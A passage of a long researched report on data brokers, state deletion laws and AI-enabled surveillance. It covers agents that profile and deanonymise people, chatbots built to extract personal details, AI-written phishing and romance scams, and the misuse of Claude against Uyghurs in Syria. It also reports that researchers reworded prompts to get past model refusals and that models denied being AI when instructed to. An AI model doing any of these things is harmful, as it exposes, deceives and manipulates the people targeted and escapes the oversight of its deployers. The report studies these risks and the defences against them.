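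DROP can also miss location data. A broker that holds only advertising IDs and location histories can match a deletion request only if the resident has entered their phone's advertising ID. CalPrivacy recommends entering it to improve the chances of a match, but the field is optional. Many people presumably leave it blank because they would have to search their phone's settings for the ID. For them, DROP may delete a marketing profile but leave the location history in place.

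### SalesIntel

Registration is supposed to reveal the activities of companies like SalesIntel Research, a Virginia company. CalPrivacy's *In the Matter of Salesintel Research, Inc* (2026) records that SalesIntel offered more than 200 million professional contacts and 54 million mobile phone numbers. Each contact came with the person's job title, seniority and place in their employer's organisation chart.

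SalesIntel also sold relationship mapping, inviting clients to "map the buying committee" at companies that seemed ready to buy. Another product identified which companies had visited a client's website and supplied contact details for people there. A third followed "champions", employees who had favoured the client's product, when they moved to new jobs. In the Porto example, an analyst had to work out that the wholesaler's former purchasing manager had joined a shipping company. SalesIntel tracked such job changes automatically and supplied the person's phone number.

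None of this was illegal. CalPrivacy acted because SalesIntel had been a data broker in 2024 and had not registered by the 31 January 2025 deadline. In August 2026 the company agreed to pay $36,400, made up of the $6,600 registration fee it had missed and $29,800, which equals 149 days at the Act's rate of $200 a day. The payment comes to less than two hundredths of a cent per contact. SalesIntel had registered on time in 2026 and also promised to honour DROP requests, according to Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers*, and that promise affects its business more than the fine does.

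Other fines have been similar. Datamasters, which sold lists of people with Alzheimer's disease and other conditions, paid $45,000. The financial-data company S&P Global paid $62,600, a little over two minutes of its revenue, for registering 313 days late. CalPrivacy's *Board decisions* lists Delete Act decisions on ten companies between late July 2025 and August 2026. By comparison, CalPrivacy announced in November that the car-rental company Hertz will pay $1.55 million for breaking California's general privacy law (*Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine*, 2026).

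The maximum penalty for not registering is $73,000 a year, whether a broker has files on a thousand people or 200 million. The penalty for ignoring deletion requests is $200 per request per day, so a broker that ignored 100,000 valid requests for one 45-day cycle could owe $900 million. No regulator would collect that much from a small company, but the threat gives brokers a strong reason to process requests once they have registered. It also gives dishonest brokers a reason not to register.

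Some brokers register but give false answers. In September 2026 CalPrivacy warned that an incorrect entry costs a broker $200 for each day it stays in the registry, whether or not the error was intentional. Brokers must disclose whether they collected data such as union membership, immigration status or precise location, and whether they shared data with governments, police, the four foreign adversaries or developers of generative AI. Because some answers are false, counts based on the registry, including The Capitol Forum's count of brokers that sold to government agencies, are probably too low.

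### What the platform misses

DROP can't reach a broker that has not registered. In April 2025 Privacy Rights Clearinghouse and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, two campaign groups, compared the state registries and found about 750 groups of affiliated brokers. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Why Are Hundreds of Data Brokers not Registering with States?* reports that 291 companies registered elsewhere were missing from California's list, 309 from Vermont's, 475 from Oregon's and 524 from Texas's. Some may not have had to register, because the states define a broker differently and a company may not sell data about Californians. The California list has since grown to more than 650, which suggests that the fines and the publicity around DROP have had some effect. Brokers that have never registered anywhere would not appear in the comparison.

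The exemptions matter more for anyone worried about dossiers. Brokers may keep information from public records, such as property deeds and court files, and companies may keep what a person gave them directly. Credit-reporting law covers credit bureaus' files instead. DROP may therefore remove a homeowner's old mobile number and inferred interest in boating but leave their address.

A deletion request also doesn't remove copies that the broker has already sold. The Act requires the broker to pass the request on to contractors who process data for it, but not to its past customers. The Kochava order is better on this point because it gives people a way to find or contact the buyers.

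DROP covers only California residents. Davis+Gilbert's *Vermont and New Jersey Data Broker Laws* (2026) reports that Vermont has ordered a study of a similar platform and tightened the checks brokers must make on their buyers. Those checks resemble the ones the FTC required of ChoicePoint in 2006 but apply to the whole industry.

### New Jersey's expensive law

New Jersey took a harsher approach in 2026. Legislators introduced a bill on 28 June, and Governor Mikie Sherrill signed it two days later. Brandmeyer points out in *Data Brokers & Beyond* that the law also covers companies that sell their own customers' data to brokers, which no other state's registry does.

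| | California's Delete Act | New Jersey's law |
|---|---|---|
| Annual fee | About $6,000 | $5,000 to $1.5 million, depending on the number of residents |
| Fine for not registering | $200 a day | $2,500 a day |
| Sale of sensitive data, including precise location | Allowed until the person asks for deletion | Banned, with a fine of $50,000 per record |
| Single deletion request | Yes | No |
| Position in late 2026 | In force | Registry delayed, enforcement in doubt |

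At New Jersey's rate, SalesIntel would have owed $372,500 for its 149 days, plus the fee. New Jersey's ban on selling precise location also goes further than the FTC's orders, because it covers ordinary places such as coffee shops as well as sensitive ones such as clinics. Someone whose location data reveals only a home and a workplace would be better protected in New Jersey than under any of the federal settlements.

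New Jersey is not enforcing the law, however. Its legislators had overlooked their own campaigns, which use voter files containing details such as race and religion. The state has more than 6.7 million registered voters, so at $50,000 per record, selling one complete file with these details could in theory bring a fine of $335 billion. A strategist at Data Trust, the main supplier of Republican voter data, told Greenwood (2026), in *'It Would Cost Us Millions'*, that the company might have to drop New Jersey from its file.

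An official in the governor's administration soon said that the state would not enforce the law until the legislature fixed it, according to WilmerHale's *New Jersey Enacts Law Establishing Data Broker Registration Regime* (2026). New Jersey Globe's *Confusion persists over enforcement of N.J. data privacy law* reports that a later official statement did not confirm this. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Update on New Jersey's New Data Broker Rule* (2026) reports that registration is now due to run from April to June 2027.

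The proposed fix may weaken the law considerably. *NJ lawmakers' bid to fix law targeting data brokers* (Biryukov, 2026) describes a bill that would cut the top fee to $900,000 and let campaigns and some nonprofits buy sensitive data. A state Senate committee approved it three to two. As drafted, the bill would ban only sales from one business to another. Matt Schwartz of Consumer Reports told the committee that a broker could then sell to an individual, who could resell the data to a company. The senators who voted for the bill said it was not ready for a final vote.

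California's law is cheaper and narrower, but it has so far led to more data being deleted. Brokers had to register from 2020, and the legislature added the deletion duty later, so brokers had years to prepare and the regulator already had a list of brokers to send requests to.

### Does deletion hide anyone from an AI agent?

Deleting brokers' records probably makes only a small difference to what an AI agent can find on the open web. Many people-search sites are data brokers, and their pages put a person's age, relatives, phone numbers and past addresses in one place. Without those pages, an agent can still piece the information together in minutes from employers' websites, local news, court records and the person's own posts, which DROP doesn't cover. Deletion therefore only slightly raises s, the effort of finding and joining records in the earlier formula.

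Deletion works better for data that was never on the open web, such as location trails and unlisted mobile numbers. A private intelligence firm that buys from registered brokers would find less on a Californian who had used DROP, and might have to go back to paying for a surveillance team. Deletion would make little difference to a landlord with a chatbot subscription, who could not easily have bought that data anyway.

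These are inferences, because there seems to be no published test. Researchers could run a simple one by asking the same agent to profile a group of volunteers before their DROP requests and again six months later, alongside a comparison group that made no request. CalPrivacy's figures count the brokers that deleted something but don't measure how much a stranger can still find out.

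## What an AI agent can find out about a person

An AI agent can answer intrusive questions about someone as well as professional investigators can, for about an eighteenth of the price. *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) showed this with volunteers who had agreed to let an agent look into their families, relationships and whereabouts. The agent used only sources that anyone can query online. It also wrote long dossiers on the volunteers, who nearly always found at least one mistake.

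### Inferring traits and matching accounts

Researchers had automated parts of this work before. In 2023 Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich gave language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked the models to infer traits such as age, income and location, which the users had often not stated. For instance, someone who complains about waiting to make a hook turn probably drives in Melbourne, where cars at many junctions turn right from the left-hand lane. The best model, GPT-4, got about 85 percent of the traits right on its first guess. People who had read the same comments wrote the answer key, so the score partly measures agreement with human guesses.

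In *Social-HUMINT*, Casoria and Romano (2026) tested a system on real participants' public social media accounts. It scored an F1 of 97.3 percent at extracting facts, and the traits it inferred scored 4.73 out of 5. It also predicted, significantly better than chance, which of several personalised approaches each participant would find most appealing. This supports the idea that a profile helps most in starting a conversation, as Black Cube's invitation to McGowan did. But the participants were ranking options in a study, and they might have been more suspicious of a message from a real stranger.

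An investigator who has a list of someone's traits still needs to find out who the person is. Lermen and colleagues tried to match Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles, match people across Reddit's film forums, and rejoin two halves of one user's Reddit history. In their method, a language model picks out the revealing details in someone's posts, a search finds the profiles that resemble them most closely, and a model compares the best candidates and decides whether any is the same person. In these tests the method found up to 68 percent of the true matches at 90 percent precision, while the best method without a language model found almost none.

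Precision can fall sharply outside a test. If an investigator had 1,000 anonymous accounts, all belonging to people in the collection of named profiles, the method would at those rates identify 680 correctly and about 76 wrongly. If only 100 of the accounts belonged to people in the collection, it would identify about 68 of them correctly. If it still made 76 wrong matches, more than half of its matches would be wrong.

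The researchers also gave an agent full internet access and 125 interviews with scientists, which the AI company Anthropic had published with some details removed. The agent correctly identified at least nine of the scientists, without any tricks to bypass the model's safeguards. The Decoder's *AI can link fake online names to real identities in minutes* reports this as nine of the 33 people analysed, or 27 percent, while CyberScoop reports it as nine of all 125, or 7 percent. The 27 percent figure describes the risk to a typical scientist only if the 33 resembled the rest.

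### The same questions for investigators and an agent

Daniel Paleka and Simon Lermen, who had worked on the matching study, then led the work on mass profiling. Their team hired three professional investigators at an average of $72 an hour, according to the Russian news report *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается* (Antipov, 2026). The investigators and the agent had to answer the same 88 questions about seven volunteers, covering subjects such as relatives, romantic relationships and where they lived. The investigators could use their usual tools, paid databases and AI services.

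The investigators had answered 55 percent of the questions correctly after about four hours on a case, at an average cost of $284. The agent reached the same score for $16. With an average budget of $70, it answered 78 percent correctly, including 15 questions that none of the three investigators could answer.

The agent's first correct answers cost much less than its later ones. There were between 12 and 13 questions per volunteer, so a score of 55 percent means about seven correct answers, at roughly $2.30 each for the agent and $41 each for the investigators. The agent then spent another $54 to get about three more, at nearly $19 each. It is therefore more useful to a client who wants a rough idea of thousands of people than to one who needs every fact about a single person.

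Seven people are a small sample. A score of 55 percent on 88 independent questions would have a margin of error of about 10 points either way. The real margin is probably wider because questions about the same person are not independent. All of them are easier to answer if the person has a rare name and a busy public life. The gap between $16 and $284 is so large that a bigger sample would probably shrink it but not close it. The agent's 23-point lead at $70 is less certain.

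The investigators in the test also could not interview witnesses, visit places or consult records that exist only offline. Ergo's investigator learned about Meyer mostly by contacting people who knew him, which an agent limited to online searches could not have done. In the formula c = s + t + r, the study measured s, the cost of finding and joining records, but not t, the cost of getting people to talk.

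The investigators had access to AI, so a chatbot may have produced some of their 55 percent, in which case unaided investigators would have done worse. Investigators can also use AI to lower their own prices. A private intelligence firm could run the agent for $70 and pay an investigator for an hour to check the result. The client would then pay $142, half of what the investigators cost in the test, and probably get more correct answers.

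### Dossiers that their subjects could check

In the other study, the agent wrote dossiers on about 140 volunteers. It started with a name and enough detail to rule out other people with the same name, whereas Clearview's InquiryIQ starts with a face. The average dossier had 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost about $100. The volunteers had given informed consent, and the project had gone through an ethics review, according to 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese report on the study.

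Eighty-nine volunteers read their dossiers in full and answered a questionnaire. They rated the accuracy 8.2 out of 10 on average. About 80 percent found at least one fact they thought would be extremely hard to discover, and the median number of surprising findings was 11. Their median estimate of the time a person would need to produce something comparable was 30 hours. Another 12 percent doubted that a human specialist could do it at all.

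The estimate of 30 hours is weaker evidence than the contest with the investigators, because most people have never investigated anyone and may overestimate how hard it is to find a fact they thought was hidden. The roughly 50 volunteers who did not complete the questionnaire might also have been less impressed. Volunteers also don't represent the public. They may be unusually active online, which would make them easier to profile.

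Some of the discoveries were serious. One dossier reconstructed the dates of two of a volunteer's romantic relationships and showed that they had overlapped, exposing an affair the volunteer thought was well hidden. Others mentioned a relative in a psychiatric institution, a family link to a senior military officer and a father who had been missing for years. The agent linked one volunteer to an anonymous social media account and worked out the home address of another, who was certain it was not online.

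Much of this came from combining facts that looked harmless separately, including things that relatives and friends had posted. The agent also went beyond web searches and could, for example, infer a programmer's time zone from the timestamps on published code. The researchers withheld the agent because of the risk of misuse.

The agent could also use commercial databases, including services that search data from past leaks. Anyone can query these services, so they count as open-source intelligence under the usual definition, but the people in the leaked files never published that information. California's deletion platform can't help them much, since a seller of stolen data is unlikely to register. A reputable private intelligence firm might avoid these services for legal reasons and so get worse results than the researchers did.

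Twenty-seven percent of the volunteers thought the information could do serious harm to them or people close to them. The volunteers had read it in private, as part of a study. For someone hiding from a violent former partner, the home address alone could be dangerous.

### Mistakes in nearly every dossier

About 97 percent of the volunteers found at least one error. In a closer analysis of the material on 20 of them, about 3 percent of the statements were false and another 2 percent could not be settled.

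These figures are consistent with the high ratings for accuracy. If 3 percent of statements are false and the errors are independent, the chance that a dossier with 115 statements contains at least one is

1 − 0.97¹¹⁵ ≈ 97 percent.

A 12,800-word dossier probably contains more statements than that. If it contained 300, or one for every 43 words, about nine would be false.

Some errors were harmless, as when the agent mistook a family cat's Facebook page for the profile of the volunteer's sister. But it also wrongly accused a volunteer of exaggerating their achievements, which the volunteer said could end a career. 爱范儿 reports that 13 percent of the false statements assessed could have done significant harm. With nine false statements in a dossier, that would mean about one such statement per person.

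A false statement is more convincing when the statements around it are true, because a reader who recognises the right employer, home town and photographs has good reason to trust the next paragraph. The volunteers could spot the cat because they knew their own families, but an employer or a suspicious neighbour could not, and the subject normally never sees the file.

Careful reading would catch some of these errors, but an average dossier takes about 53 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. That costs $64 at the investigators' hourly rate, not counting the time needed to check sources. Clients who care about accuracy will pay that, but a client sorting thousands of people may prefer to accept the errors, because most of the harm falls on the people wrongly described.

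### What a million dollars buys

The table uses the earlier formula, n = B / c, with a budget of $1 million and the study's prices. The cost in the last row is the volunteers' estimate of 30 hours multiplied by the investigators' rate of $72 an hour.

| Who does the work | Result | Cost per person | People for $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators | 55 percent of questions right | $284 | about 3,500 |
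| Agent | 55 percent of questions right | $16 | 62,500 |
| Agent | 78 percent of questions right | $70 | about 14,300 |
| Agent | Dossier of 12,800 words | $100 | 10,000 |
| Human, as the volunteers estimated | Comparable dossier | $2,160 | about 460 |

The cost of human checking considerably reduces how many people the million dollars could cover. If an investigator spent only 15 minutes on each $16 result, the extra $18 would more than double the price, and the money would cover about 29,400 people instead of 62,500. Reading each full dossier once would cut the number of dossiers from 10,000 to about 6,100. Even if the agent cost nothing, the client could pay for only about 15,600 readings.

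The calculation also omits any legal risk and the cost of building the agent. It assumes that the rest of the population is as easy to investigate as the volunteers. The last row is the least reliable, because nobody did the 30 hours of work.

The fall in price matters as much for smaller jobs as for the $1 million budgets of governments and large companies. A company hunting for a leaker, as Hewlett-Packard was, would pay investigators $568,000 to get the same 55 percent of answers about 2,000 employees. The agent would cost $32,000, which a security department might spend without asking the board. Most of those employees would be innocent, and nobody would have investigated them at the old price.

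Paleka and colleagues are also concerned about speech. They argue that without legal limits AI gives governments and others unprecedented power over individuals. A government could identify its pseudonymous critics by matching their accounts, then order a file on each one. At $16 a person, it would not need to limit the files to its most important critics.

### Laying false trails

The researchers tested one form of self-protection on a single volunteer. They planted false details online that were easy to reverse and unlikely to attract anyone else's attention. They included thanks to a nonexistent girlfriend in an academic paper, changed the volunteer's year of birth and home town on social platforms, and altered the dates of an internship on LinkedIn.

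None of this misled the agent. It compared the false details with other sources and wrote in the dossier that the volunteer was deliberately attempting some light obfuscation. Only the invented girlfriend had any effect, making the agent spend 5 percent more of its budget on checking. That adds about $5 to a $100 dossier. If everybody planted a similar detail, a million dollars would still cover about 9,500 people.

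One person's result doesn't prove that decoys never work, and a more elaborate deception might have done better. But it would also have been harder and riskier. Someone who keeps up a false birthplace for years has to deceive friends and colleagues as well as the software, and a false date on LinkedIn could cause trouble with an employer. A client who reads that the subject has planted false information may also think the subject has something to hide.

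People can also remove true information about themselves, an approach the decoy test did not measure. The easiest step is to check the default settings. Casoria and Romano note that Instagram, X and TikTok accounts are public by default, except for those of TikTok users under 16. Even a private TikTok account shows the username, nickname and profile photograph. People can close accounts they no longer use, but they have little control over what others publish, such as a cousin's wedding album or a university's old list of prizewinners.

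People who post under a pseudonym have more trouble protecting themselves, because the matching method of Lermen and colleagues works on the content of ordinary posts. A different username offers little protection to someone who discusses the same employer, hobby and home town on both accounts. Leaving such details out is safest, but it may limit what they can discuss.

### Useful investigations and the case for limits

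The same skills have good uses. On 30 January 2026 the US Department of Justice released about three million pages of documents about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. At two minutes a page, one person would need about 50 years of full-time work to read them all. *Epstein Files Engine* (Nguyen, Freedman and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent that the New York Times built to search them. It turned reporters' questions into database queries, searched the files along with the newspaper's archive and outside headlines, and gave answers with citations that they could check. It also matched duplicate documents, which helped reporters see what was new. More than 100 journalists used it, and it contributed to at least 20 published stories.

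The newspaper's agent avoided some of the dangers of the dossiers. It searched a fixed collection that a government had released, and reporters checked the answers before publishing under their own names. People named in a story can read it and demand a correction. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that such agents are most useful to newsrooms for exploring source material and should not write stories autonomously. A private intelligence firm could adopt the citations and the checking, but the people it investigated would still not see the result.

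Cheaper investigations also help people who could never have hired Kroll. A small exporter could check a distributor for $16, and a tenant could find out whether a prospective landlord had a record of keeping deposits. People could also order a dossier on themselves to learn what a stranger might find, which is close to the purpose Casoria and Romano intend. These uses are a serious objection to a flat ban, since they involve searches much like a stalker's.

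Paleka and colleagues want AI companies to treat intrusive investigations of ordinary people as a priority among misuses, and to test models for this ability before release, as they already do for hacking. Such a test is feasible, since the 88 questions are more or less a prototype. The companies would have to decide what to do with a model that scored well. The ability is hard to separate from general research skill, because an agent that can trace a company's owners through foreign registers can probably trace a person's relatives too.

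The model could refuse to profile people. In the questionnaire, 42 percent of the volunteers thought that AI assistants should usually refuse such requests, 14 percent thought they should usually help, and the rest chose neither answer. Refusal works only if the model recognises what the user is doing, and a user can split an investigation into innocent-looking questions. Users can also get around a refusal by falsely claiming that a dossier is about themselves. Checking the claim would mean asking for proof of identity, which creates another file of personal data.

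AI companies could more easily limit how many people a user looks up, much as banks can limit failed login attempts. A company can distinguish a user who asks about one landlord from one who submits 500 names a day without judging anyone's motives. Such a limit would hinder mass profiling but would not stop an abusive former partner, who needs only one dossier. It also would not apply to someone running a freely downloadable model, so the rules that AI companies set for their own users can cover only part of the problem.

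爱范儿 argues that the law should also cover the automated mass collection and analysis of public information, and that platforms should reconsider how long they keep users' data and how much of it they show. European data-protection law already applies to information people have made public, as the regulators who fined Clearview insisted. In the United States, the Supreme Court's 1989 ruling on FBI rap sheets limits only what the government must release, so it does not restrict a private client who uses an AI agent.

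## AI systems that draw information out of people

Much of what clients want to know, such as why a purchasing manager left, is not written down, so somebody has to ask. Language models can now ask some of the questions, which could make it cheaper to get people to talk.

People reveal confidential information in conversation for ordinary reasons. Someone who has just been told a secret feels some pressure to share one in return. Praise for a person's work encourages them to explain how they do it. Holding back seems pointless with a stranger who already appears to know the field, and people like to correct an expert's small mistakes. They also talk more freely if they believe nobody else will hear.

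A model can supply most of this. It writes fluently in many languages, can discuss furniture distribution or drug trials well enough to pass for a colleague, and doesn't lose patience. It can also hold hundreds of conversations at once. A conversation may feel even more private with a machine. *Disclose with Care* (Li, Xiao and Li, 2026) cites earlier research in which people told computers more than they told human interviewers, partly because a computer seemed less likely to judge them. But a model can't meet anyone in person, and it has no real past for a suspicious person to check.

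### Chatbots built to collect personal details

In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 502 people to one of 12 chatbots, which combined three freely available models with four sets of instructions. The ordinary chatbots only made conversation, while the direct ones asked for personal details at every turn. The helpful ones answered the user's question before asking for details. The sympathetic ones did the same and also offered empathy, stories about other people's experiences and assurances of confidentiality. Participants learned the purpose of the study only afterwards.

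The ordinary chatbot collected almost nothing. The direct and helpful ones collected the most, but their users noticed, and one complained of feeling "like I was being interrogated". Many of those users lied. The researchers confirmed 40 cases of false details, 33 of them in conversations with the direct or helpful chatbots and only four with the sympathetic one. The sympathetic chatbot collected less than those two but far more than the ordinary one, and users trusted it about as much as the ordinary one.

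Zhan and colleagues consider sympathy the most effective strategy. That is true for a client who needs accurate answers, because every lie adds to the work of checking them. A client who only wanted as much data as possible would choose one of the blunter chatbots.

Most of the details people gave were not very sensitive. The most common were age, hobbies and country, which a data broker could supply very cheaply. The accompanying stories were more valuable. People described awkward relations with colleagues and poor pay, and one gave the names, addresses and occupations of siblings, who had no say in it.

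The models would have refused a plain instruction to collect personal data, but the researchers got round this by rewording it. The largest model drew out significantly more personal data than the two smaller ones. Still, some of the models that worked were small enough to run on certain phones, so a firm wouldn't need an AI company's permission to use them.

### Getting a stranger to reply

Zhan's participants had agreed to chat, as had people in most of the persuasion trials. Phishing experiments measure the earlier step of getting a stranger to respond.

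*Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026; first appeared in 2024) describes an early experiment that sent emails to 101 people in four groups. Twelve percent clicked the link in an ordinary scam email, compared with 54 percent for emails by human experts, 54 percent for emails that AI had researched and written alone, and 56 percent when a person helped the AI. The results suggested that AI had already caught up with experts, but the experiment was too small to show that the two were equally good. With about 25 people in each group, the margin of error around 54 percent is roughly 20 points either way.

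*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) found that phishing emails personalised by software were less effective than those personalised by people. The researchers emailed 7,741 people at a university as part of its security training. Their software searched the web for each email address, wrote a short profile of its owner and composed a message to suit. About 4 percent of recipients clicked on generic emails, whether a person or a model had written them. The click rate was 10.0 percent for emails personalised by the software and 24.2 percent for emails personalised by people. Only 99 people received the emails personalised by people, but even the low end of the likely range for that group, about 16 percent, is well above the software's result. The researchers used small models on their own hardware, so a better model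 would probably narrow the gap.

The software was much cheaper, however. People took nearly 12 hours to write 100 emails. At the $72 an hour that Paleka and colleagues paid their investigators, each click would have cost about $36. The software took 45 seconds per email and cost about three cents, or roughly 30 cents per click. A human writer is still the better choice for a client who needs one particular person to respond, but the software is better for a client who would settle for any of 3,000 employees.

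Knowing about someone added almost nothing once a model was already arguing with them, but in this experiment it made strangers about two and a half times as likely to respond. But the people with the most material online clicked least, apparently because the models turned detailed profiles into vague emails. Such people may also be warier.

In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) tested which details make a message believable by showing 180 American workers simulated emails that GPT-4o had written from increasing amounts of information about their jobs. When the model was given only the workplace, people said they would open the link 31.9 percent of the time. When it also had their name, duties, a coworker's name and a shared project, they said so 43.0 percent of the time. Wrong details had the opposite effect. One participant became suspicious of an email that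 mentioned lesson plans, which were not part of the job.

The participants were only saying what they would do, and they knew that the emails were fake. Among the responses that rejected the link, the share that chose to report the email fell from 37 percent to 28 percent as the detail increased. This drop may matter as much to an investigator, because an approach that draws fewer complaints can go on for longer. Ergo's inquiries for Uber came to light because the people it called told their friends.

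The university's spam filter flagged only one of 3,949 test emails. Heiding and colleagues had better results with a language model, which sorted 381 emails with about 97 percent accuracy and no false alarms. But an email that only invites someone to talk may contain nothing suspicious.

### A week of friendly messages

In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied romance scams, in which a stranger wins someone's trust over weeks before steering them into a fake investment. They tested whether a language model could keep up a false friendship. For seven days, volunteers exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners they believed were human, but one was a language model whose software added typing errors and delayed its replies. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

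Of the 22 people who finished the study, ten did what the model asked and four did what the human asked. Participants also trusted the model more and sent it 70 to 80 percent of their messages. One found its company "almost addictive". A few briefly doubted that it was human, usually because it knew so much.

The human partners were university staff with six hours' training, so they were much less skilled than a professional. The two partners also recommended different apps, and ten other volunteers dropped out. The study is good evidence that a model can maintain an identity for a week, but not that it could do so as well as "Diana Filip".

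The researchers also interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations, most of them trafficked. In one compound, 87 percent of the staff did the early work of finding victims and winning their trust. All 34 people interviewed from late 2024 onwards said workers there used ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. The scammers had not automated the whole conversation because forced labour was still cheaper. Senior staff took over to extract the money.

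Three widely used moderation tools flagged none of the scam conversations that the researchers tested, because most of the messages were simply kind.

### An operator without Arabic

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an operation, labelled GTG-14010, that used the company's model Claude to approach people in Syria. Anthropic considers the operation aligned with the Chinese government. The targets were Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people from Xinjiang in western China, who had recently joined the new Syrian army in units that China regards as terrorist. The operator worked in Chinese and did not know Arabic.

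Separate software copied messages in bulk from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. The operator then had Claude turn them into Chinese-language records, match identities across platforms and profile people who might have access to the units. The profiles covered money troubles, separation from family and loss of belief in the cause. The operator also looked for people with relatives in Xinjiang, though using those relatives as leverage would depend on cooperation from China's domestic security services. Mulligan, a former CIA officer, lists a recruit's traditional motives as money, ideology, compromise and ego, and the profiles covered at least the first three.

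The approach lasted several days. Claude planned it, scored candidates on how approachable they were, drafted messages in Syrian dialect and translated the replies as they came in. It also played an Arabic-speaking "expert" who checked the dialect, military vocabulary and psychology of the deception. The operator offered people payment for reports on the units. Claude then put the results into a format that Anthropic suspects was meant for a case officer, who would take over the relationship.

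Claude declined several requests, including ones for covert interrogation and for large numbers of fake personas. It helped with the rest, probably because translating a reply or checking a dialect looks like ordinary work, while the purpose of a request for covert interrogation is obvious. The refusals limited what the operator could do, but the people in Syria still received the messages.

The operator also drafted bids and brochures for surveillance platforms aimed at Chinese government offices, and planned a campaign against Uyghur journalists abroad. The bids suggest that the operator was a surveillance vendor looking for customers, but Anthropic has only low confidence that it was a contractor for Chinese state security rather than part of the agency. Anthropic banned the accounts. It reports an attempted recruitment but no successful one. However, it could see only what passed through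 Claude, so it might have missed a success.

In Syria, one operator used a general-purpose AI model in place of the kind of foreign-born staff that Black Cube recruits. The operator still chose the targets and ran the conversations, but the operation no longer needed an Arabic speaker.

### Expert networks and insider trading

Expert networks charge investors and consultants for calls with people who know an industry from the inside, such as a former supplier or a doctor who runs drug trials. The expert is paid and knows that the caller is a client, so this usually isn't elicitation. But the expert may reveal something a listed company has not yet published. In the United States, trading on such a tip can be a crime if the expert broke a duty by passing it on.

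American prosecutors brought a series of insider-trading cases between about 2009 and 2014. The first big one was against Raj Rajaratnam, the founder of the hedge fund Galleon, whose phone the FBI had tapped. Rajaratnam, who relied mainly on personal contacts, was sentenced to 11 years in prison. Investigators then turned to Primary Global Research, a Californian expert network where some consultants had passed on unpublished figures from technology companies. James Fleishman, a manager there, was sentenced to 30 months and Winifred Jiau, a consultant, to four years.

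The most lucrative case depended on one doctor, Sidney Gilman, a University of Michigan neurologist who chaired the safety committee for a trial of an Alzheimer's drug and sold consultations at about $1,000 an hour. Mathew Martoma, a portfolio manager at the hedge fund SAC Capital, met him through an expert network. In July 2008 Gilman told Martoma the trial's disappointing results before they were public, and SAC made profits and avoided losses worth about $275 million. SAC pleaded guilty in 2013 and agreed to penalties of $1.8 billion, and Martoma was sentenced to nine years in prison in 2014. Gilman cooperated with prosecutors, who did not charge him.

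Unlike in the Hewlett-Packard case, the client went to prison and the source did not, because the law makes the client's own trade the offence. Brokers also keep records of trades, so prosecutors could compare the date of a call with the date of a sale.

Funds and networks responded with compliance rules. Networks screened experts, barred them from discussing their current employer and often made them wait months after leaving a job before they could talk about it. Experts had to promise not to reveal confidential information. Many funds required approval for each call, and some recorded calls or had a compliance officer listen in. In 2011 Massachusetts began requiring the investment advisers it supervised to get written assurances from experts they paid through a network.

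These rules can't stop two people from meeting elsewhere. Martoma got the details of the trial by flying to Michigan to see Gilman in his office. It is also hard to tell how much the rules achieved, because the law changed soon afterwards. In December 2014 a federal appeals court overturned two hedge-fund managers' convictions, partly because prosecutors had not shown that the managers knew the insiders had received a benefit. That made similar cases harder to bring, at least until the Supreme Court rejected part of the reasoning in 2016.

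### Would the rules work for AI interviewers?

Researchers and companies now use language models to conduct interviews, and Anthropic has a tool for this. Li and colleagues built an interviewing program that works in a loop. One part writes the next question, which may be a follow-up or a new topic. A second checks that each question is relevant, and a third decides whether the answers have covered enough to move on. The model's instructions are to draw out a concrete personal story, because general opinions make poor data.

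Concrete stories can also identify people. Li and colleagues had 188 people discuss their use of AI in job interviews, a subject many might prefer to discuss anonymously. One group could not change its answers afterwards, a second could edit them freely, and a third could edit them with software that highlighted identifying details and suggested vaguer wording. The suggestions significantly reduced the identifying details without making the answers less useful. Free editing sometimes made things worse because people added new details. All three groups felt about equally in control, so that feeling was a poor guide to how well they were protected.

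Some of the expert-network rules would be easier to apply to an AI interviewer, because it can record conversations automatically. It could also turn away anyone who says they work for a listed company, though, like the networks, it would often have to take their word. But a recording that protects a fund's compliance department can expose the person who spoke, even with some details removed, as Lermen and colleagues showed.

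Supervision is harder because no compliance officer could listen to 5,000 interviews at once. A second model could read them as they happened and stop any in which someone began to describe, say, unpublished sales figures. Li's program already checks every exchange, so the design is plausible, but checking for inside information is harder than checking that a question is relevant.

Many harmless answers can together reveal something that even a perfect supervisor would miss. Suppose an AI interviewer asks 400 workers, each at a different branch of one retail chain, whether their shop is busier than last year. Each answer alone reveals little about the company's results. Together, if the sample is fair, they show the share of busier branches to within about five percentage points, perhaps weeks before the company reports. American analysts are generally allowed to combine unimportant pieces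 of information, but this permission mattered less when an analyst could make only 20 calls a quarter.

An interviewee should at least be able to find out whether the interviewer is human. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) describes tests of whether commercial voice and text models admit to being AI when asked. Models were less likely to admit it when they were given longer descriptions of the characters they were playing. An instruction to be honest helped in some settings, but when the other instructions worked against disclosure, the models still admitted to being AI less than a quarter of the time, and often never. Gressel's team needed only a single sentence to get two leading models to deny being AI. Because a model's training is not a reliable safeguard, a disclosure rule would have to bind the company that runs the interviewer.

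Expert-network rules have little legal force outside finance because they protect investors and listed companies. A private intelligence firm might have an AI interviewer contact a family business's former purchasing manager in Porto, supposedly for market research. Nobody is trading shares, so the rules do nothing to protect the manager if they talk too freely about the business.

### The case for human officers

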